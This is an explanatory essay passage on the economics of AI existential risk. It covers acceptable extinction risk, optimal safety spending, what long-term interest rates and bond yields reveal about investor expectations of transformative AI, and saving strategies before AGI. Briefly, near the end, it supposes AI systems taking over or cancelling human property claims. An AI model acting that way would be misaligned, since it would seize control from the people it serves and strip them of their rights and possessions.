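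Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than extra wealth does. In the simple version of the model, doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50 percent even with no gain in wealth, because a half chance of living twice as long gives the same expected years of life. If consumption also rose tenfold, the limit would be about 57 percent with risk aversion of 2. The benefit of longer life does not level off as the benefit of wealth does, because another healthy year is worth about as much as the one before.

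Jones's figure of 29 percent is lower because he gives later years less weight. When the death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, but with a discount rate of 1 percent the weighted total of expected years rises only from 50 to about 67. The result also depends on the assumption that people can't get the medical advances without the risk. If slower or more specialised AI could find most of the same cures, the gamble would be much less attractive.

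Counting future generations could raise or lower the highest acceptable risk, depending on how much they would gain from AI. Suppose ten later generations, each as large as ours, would become ten times richer through ordinary growth even without AI. With risk aversion of 2, refusing the gamble gives a total score of 6 + 10 × 6.9 = 75. Winning it raises only the present generation's score, for a total of 11 × 6.9 = 75.9. The highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 13 percent to about 1.2 percent. If later generations would be only as rich as we are now without AI, they would gain as much as we would, and the limit would remain 13 percent.

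In Jones's model with unlimited consumption and risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer as well. This result relies partly on treating a larger population as a benefit in itself. Someone who cared more about people already alive, or about humanity continuing, wouldn't accept a nine in ten chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that in his models a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people disagree.

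### Who takes the risk and who gains

The models also assume that everyone shares the growth. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept an extinction risk of about 26 percent for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 6 percent. But if the owners of AI kept all the gains, as they might if wages collapsed, everyone else would gain nothing and so would accept no risk. A decision that looks reasonable for an average person could therefore be very bad for most people.

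Waiting can be better even when the risk is acceptable. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction today, below the 13 percent limit, but ten years of safety work would cut that to 5 percent. For a person with 40 years left and risk aversion of 2, starting now gives an expected total of 40 × 0.9 × 6.9, or about 248 points. Waiting gives 10 × 6 + 30 × 0.95 × 6.9, or about 257. Under log utility, though, starting now comes out slightly ahead.

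### What society should spend to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build the AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. He compares the risk with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it infected. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

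Jones's main example has a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also care about a future population as large as today's, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

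The main example is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person, but ten years of spending at 15.8 percent would cost each person about $134,000. The model appears to count the lost consumption once, although people would bear it for ten years, so the 8.1 percent average is probably also too high.

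The case for large spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, spending one year's GDP over the decade would cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points on Jones's assumptions. That reduction would be worth $125,000 to each person and cost about $85,000 each. At 1 percent, the same spending would be worth only $25,000 per person. Smaller sums could still be worthwhile at 1 percent if the first safety projects were far more effective per dollar than the model assumes.

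None of this requires anyone to care about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggested a tax on AI chips as one way to pay for safety research.

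AI companies have little reason to spend that much themselves, because a company that made its AI safer would pay the whole cost while everyone on Earth shared the benefit. Jones compares their race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab reasons that its rivals will keep racing no matter what it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it might as well race too.

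## What investors expect, and whether savings would keep their worth

Long-term interest rates should rise if lenders come to think it more likely that AI will either kill everyone or make everyone extremely rich. Someone who makes a thirty-year loan won't be around to collect it if AI has killed everyone by then. If AI has made everyone extremely rich, the lender will be repaid, but the money will add almost nothing to their life. Either expectation gives lenders a reason to spend their money now, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to get it.

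### The discount factor

Economists describe this with the stochastic discount factor, M. It measures how much people today value an extra unit of goods in a particular future, compared with an extra unit now. "Stochastic" means that M differs from one future to another. In the usual theory:

M = β × (use of an extra unit then) ÷ (use of an extra unit now)

Here β is a number slightly below 1 that reflects impatience. The price of an asset is the probability-weighted average of M × payoff over all possible futures.

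Under log utility, someone who becomes ten times richer gets a tenth as much benefit from an extra dollar as before, so M is about 0.1. With risk aversion of 2, M is about 0.01. If people had everything they could want, an extra dollar would do nothing for them and M would be zero. M would also be zero if humans went extinct, unless today's lenders care about what machines do with the money.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that finance theory normally assumes M is always above zero, because otherwise investors could get an asset for free that sometimes pays out. They allow M to be zero in both extreme futures. In utopia, M would be zero only if nothing were scarce. If people still competed for beachfront plots, an extra dollar would be worth a little, so M would be small but positive.

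### The interest rate formula

A safe loan pays the same amount in every future, so its interest rate depends only on the average of M. If growth and risk are steady, the rate is approximately:

r = ρ + m + γg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- m is the chance of extinction each year.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
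- γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses its importance as people get richer, which Jones calls risk aversion.

The three parts add up because each makes next year's money less attractive. The lender would rather have it sooner, might not be alive to spend it, and will need it less after getting richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the formula gives:

| Future that lenders expect | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
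|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as before | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| AI speeds up growth | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A real rate of 8 percent could also come from 7 percent growth and no danger, so the rate alone can't show whether lenders expect growth or danger.

If lenders began to demand higher real interest rates, people who already held long-term bonds would lose heavily. A promise of $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $41 today at a real rate of 3 percent, $10 at 8 percent and $4 at 11 percent.

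### What long-term rates show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in January 2023 to argue that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as AI that either kills everyone or raises world growth to at least 30 percent a year, a higher bar than AGI. At 30 percent growth, the formula gives a real rate of 31 percent. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and no rate in their data had exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They estimated that if investors were wrong, people who bet on rising rates could share a profit of $1 trillion or more from US government bonds alone.

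Chow and his co-authors then tested the link between growth and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Earlier studies often found little connection, but most had to estimate what inflation people expected. The 2023 paper used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Real interest rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the latest version, from June 2026, reaches the same conclusion and also finds that higher rates tend to be followed by faster growth.

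The evidence on extinction is much more indirect, since no one can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learn they may die early. People who found out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save and spend more on education. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter future, but a person who dies early can still leave money to a child, and extinction would leave no one to inherit it.

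Rates have risen since 2022. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought central banks' fight against inflation probably explained most of the rise. He also thought the rate would still be far higher if investors were confident of 30 percent growth soon, but he wouldn't try to use it to tell 5 percent growth from 3 percent.

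A long-term rate is also a weak test of whether investors see a moderate chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose there is a probability p that money will be useless by the time a bond pays, and nothing else changes. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yearly return over T years rises by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ T:

| Chance that money is useless by then | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
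|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 30-year rate of 2.75 percent would be consistent with a one in four chance of utopia or extinction by 2056 if the rate would otherwise have been about 1.8 percent. Ten-year rates are better evidence, because the same chance within ten years would add almost 3 percentage points to them. The argument therefore best supports the claim that investors do not expect AI to transform the world within a decade, which is the claim Chow and his co-authors make most firmly.

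Some companies are investing as if they expect much faster growth than bond investors do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a company can expect huge profits from AI without expecting the whole economy to grow 30 percent a year.

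### Reasons rates could stay low

The formula assumes that people know how fast they will get richer. If growth is uncertain, many save more in case things go badly, and the rate becomes:

r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²v

where v is the variance of growth. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, certain growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 5 percent. Growth that averages 5 percent but typically varies by 20 points in either direction gives only 3 percent. A risky boom can therefore lower interest rates, though it would have to be very risky.

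Growth makes an extra dollar matter less only if it leaves people with fewer things they still want to buy. If AI made it possible to buy another fifty years of healthy life in 2050, many people would rather have their money then than now. The discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* treats such new goods as a weakness in the argument but not a refutation, because most investors who expected to get much richer would probably still expect each dollar to matter less. Similarly, if people cared only about having more than their neighbours, growth that enriched everyone equally would give them no reason to save less. Neither exception applies to the prospect of extinction, which would still push interest rates up.

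The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models whose results depend heavily on who gains from AI. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household's share of the AI workers depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the main version, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI workers, so households race to buy capital beforehand. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, because when every household saves more, none gets ahead and they all consume less in the meantime.

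Interest rates rise because a bond, unlike a share, gives its owner no claim on AI workers. Suppose a share returns 4 percent a year, there is a 5 percent chance that AI arrives this year, and each dollar of shares would then entitle its owner to AI workers worth $2. That chance adds 10 cents per dollar (5 percent of $2), or 10 percent, to the share's expected return, so investors would buy a bond only if it paid about 14 percent. In Maresca's simulations, one-year rates reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race.

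Maresca's second model gives nearly the opposite result. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. AI moves wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect lower wages. If they expect their consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, the basic formula gives a safe rate of 1 − 1 = 0 percent, however fast the whole economy grows.

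Chow and his co-authors argued that inequality wouldn't matter much, since rich investors have the most influence on asset prices and would want to borrow against their future wealth. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people who gain most from AI trade in the market for safe bonds. If they mostly hold shares in AI companies, a low bond yield is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

### Bond yields when companies release new models

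To test how investors react to news about AI, Andrews and Farboodi compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the basic formula, they should have risen. Yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

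To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates and measured how often yields fell as much. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the many bonds they tested. A second test put the figure at 8 percent. With 30 days on either side, the two tests gave 13 and 15 percent, which most economists would not count as significant.

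The pattern was clearer when the releases were divided into good and bad news. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the expected date moved closer.

These results are hard to believe under the simplest model, which implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or post-scarcity by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. News that AI was improving would have to have made investors much more pessimistic about growth or much less worried about extinction.

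Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction or hopes of utopia could fully explain the movements in bond prices. Suppose two bonds pay on the same day in 2046, and one costs 60 cents and the other 50. If the chance that money will still matter that day rises by a tenth, both prices rise by a tenth, to 66 and 55 cents, and the first bond still costs 1.2 times as much as the second. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones and found that the price ratio changed for bonds of nine years or longer, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

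Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- AI may enrich shareholders while leaving the people who set the price of safe bonds worse off, as in Maresca's second model.
- Wealthy people save more of each extra dollar, so gains on AI shares may send more money into bonds. Ricardo Caballero has modelled this.
- Faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue for this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, where the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around 17 AI events.
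- Workers who fear for their jobs may save more and prefer safe assets, a possibility raised in PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*.

The price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the third explanation. Andrews and Farboodi think their data can't settle the question. But if fear of job losses or growing inequality is the reason, investors may be taking AGI seriously even though rates are low. That would undermine the conclusion Chow and his co-authors drew in 2023.

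### What a claim on the future would be worth

The same method can value a promise to pay one unit of goods in, say, 2046. The probabilities here are invented. An "ownership reset" is a future in which a government or AI systems cancel existing claims and hand out property on some other basis.

| Future | Probability | What the claim pays | Weight of an extra unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
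| Ordinary | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Abundance | 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Ownership reset | 15% | 0 | any | 0 |
| Extinction | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.52 |

The weight of 0.1 comes from log utility, which values an extra unit a tenth as much when people are ten times richer. In the reset, an extra unit might be extremely useful to somebody who had just lost everything, but the claim wouldn't provide it.

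The claim's price would fall to 0.34 if investors became more hopeful and moved 20 percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to abundance, and to 0.32 if they moved those points to extinction instead. Someone who saw only the price could hardly tell which had happened.

A company share behaves differently if it pays more in a richer world, say ten units under abundance instead of one. With log utility, the larger payment exactly offsets the lower weight, so the share is worth 0.70 and stays at 0.70 when 20 points move from the ordinary future to abundance. With risk aversion of 2, the weight is only 0.01, and the share falls from 0.52 to 0.34, just like the fixed claim. This is why Chow and colleagues don't treat high share prices as a good measure of how soon investors expect transformative AI.

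No asset pays its owner after everyone is dead, so a higher chance of extinction is a reason to save less and spend more now, but not to prefer gold to shares. When choosing between assets, a saver can ignore extinction and compare what each would pay in futures where people are alive and the law still protects owners.

### Whether to save for after AGI

Rudolf Laine is one of the writers who expect capital to matter more than ever after AGI. In the table's terms, he is concerned with futures where an extra unit has a weight above 1. Suppose 20 of the 50 points for the ordinary future belong instead to one where property survives but wages collapse. A person without savings then has to live on half of what they consume today, and under log utility an extra unit is worth twice as much to them. The claim's value rises from 0.52 to 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.72.

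Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. That point might come years before AI takes over. Donors who want to fund safety research or a political campaign therefore have a strong reason to spend sooner. Money they saved beyond that point would be useless for those purposes, even if banks were still open and the money still bought groceries. The argument matters much less to a family worried about rent.

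In a blog post in early 2026, Scott Alexander made fun of the rush to get rich before AGI. He argued that if property survives and people settle space, there will be so much wealth that a small gift from the richest would make everyone else rich too, perhaps with a moon each. A person who failed to save would miss out on a galaxy but could still live better than any billionaire does now, so savings would hardly matter under abundance. But this assumes that the richest give something away or that a government makes them, and Laine worries that the richest would have no reason to give.

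Savings would probably help most in a future between these two, in which many people had lost their jobs, but courts still protected bank accounts and governments had not yet agreed on a basic income. A year's wages in savings could keep a family in its home during that period. Savings would offer little protection if the government seized private property. A family that already had $50 million would gain little from another million in any of these futures.

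### Aschenbrenner's letter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, he predicted full superintelligence in 2028 and said most of today's companies would lose their value on the way. Unlike most people who discuss money after AGI, he named particular assets. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) quotes several of his predictions.

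Aschenbrenner expects long-term bonds to be "wiped out", as the formula implies if growth or danger rises sharply. He warns against moving the money into gold, because AI may make it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s. The date is a guess, but gold is vulnerable in principle, since new gold is as good as old gold. The price could fall as soon as owners believed that a spacecraft would bring gold back, long before one did.

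He expects property to lose value because robots could build almost anything, anywhere. This argument is more convincing for buildings than for land. If a house costs $500,000, including $300,000 for the land, free construction would lower the price by at most $200,000. Land in an office district could also become cheaper if nobody had to commute there, but beachfront plots would be as scarce as ever.

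He predicts that the chipmaker Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" once AI systems improve themselves. If AI could design excellent chips, that talent would no longer be scarce, although factories and electricity might be. He applies similar reasoning to the whole stock market. Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports his estimate that staff know-how and intellectual property make up $44 trillion of the $77 trillion value of US non-financial companies. Superintelligence would change the value of both, in his view. His strategy is to own assets such as computing power and memory that can earn high rents for a few years, rather than pay for profits that are supposed to last forever.

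Huxiu objects that much of Aschenbrenner's evidence comes from AI companies' own figures, and that he extends a trend in a straight line although power grids and politics could slow it. The strategy also depends on courts continuing to enforce contracts, and the letter doesn't cover who would set the rules for sharing the gains. In the table's terms, Aschenbrenner gives much more thought to abundance than to an ownership reset.

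His own results show another risk, that of buying AI shares with borrowed money. His fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter of 2026, but was still up 88.5 percent for the year by the end of September. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had about $540 at the end of June and $189 three months later. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, which fell sharply in July. Huxiu says its total bets were four times its own money. At that ratio, a 17 percent fall in the holdings wipes out about two thirds of the fund. The fund sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel within 36 hours, and Huxiu says those shares rose by 15 to 29 percent about a day later.

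The loss is therefore weak evidence against his view of AI. He could have gone bankrupt in 2026 even if his forecast for 2028 was right, because lenders wanted their money back before then. The fund has since stopped borrowing, and Aschenbrenner told investors that even if he was totally wrong, it would never again risk its existence.

### What forecasters expect

Survey estimates of when AI will overtake people vary widely and have changed quickly. In two surveys that Chow and colleagues cite, from 2018 and 2022, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task around 2060. When the same pollsters asked again in 2023, the median had moved to 2047. Metaculus forecasters are more confident, and have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent since autumn 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi. The Metaculus question is about what AI can do,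 so someone could expect human-level AI by then and still expect ordinary economic growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of experts in AI, economics and policy. In late 2025, before any of today's leading models existed, the panelists gave on average a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28 percent to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

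In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Even if people survived a takeover, lenders could lose their money if AI systems stopped honouring human claims.

These forecasts differ most in their effect on a lender. The table converts each into a constant yearly risk, the m in the interest rate formula. The first two rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. "Superforecasters" are people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The part of Christiano's warning that Forbes Australia quoted didn't include a percentage, so the last row uses 30 percent only as an example.

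| Forecast | Chance | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | to 2100 | 0.005% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 3% | to 2100 | 0.04% |
| Extinction or similar, median AI researcher in 2023 | 5% | 100 years | 0.05% |
| Takeover, illustrating a "high risk" | 30% | 3 years | 12% |

The first three forecasts, spread evenly over the period, would add at most 0.05 percentage points to interest rates, which is too little to detect. Bond prices therefore can't show whether the superforecasters or the experts are right, even though the experts' figure is eight times as high. If investors believed the yearly risk was 12 percent, the effect would be obvious, at least in bonds that come due within a few years.

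Forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than such groups predict, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of the chance of extinction, because people can be wrong about how quickly AI will improve and still be right about the risk of extinction.
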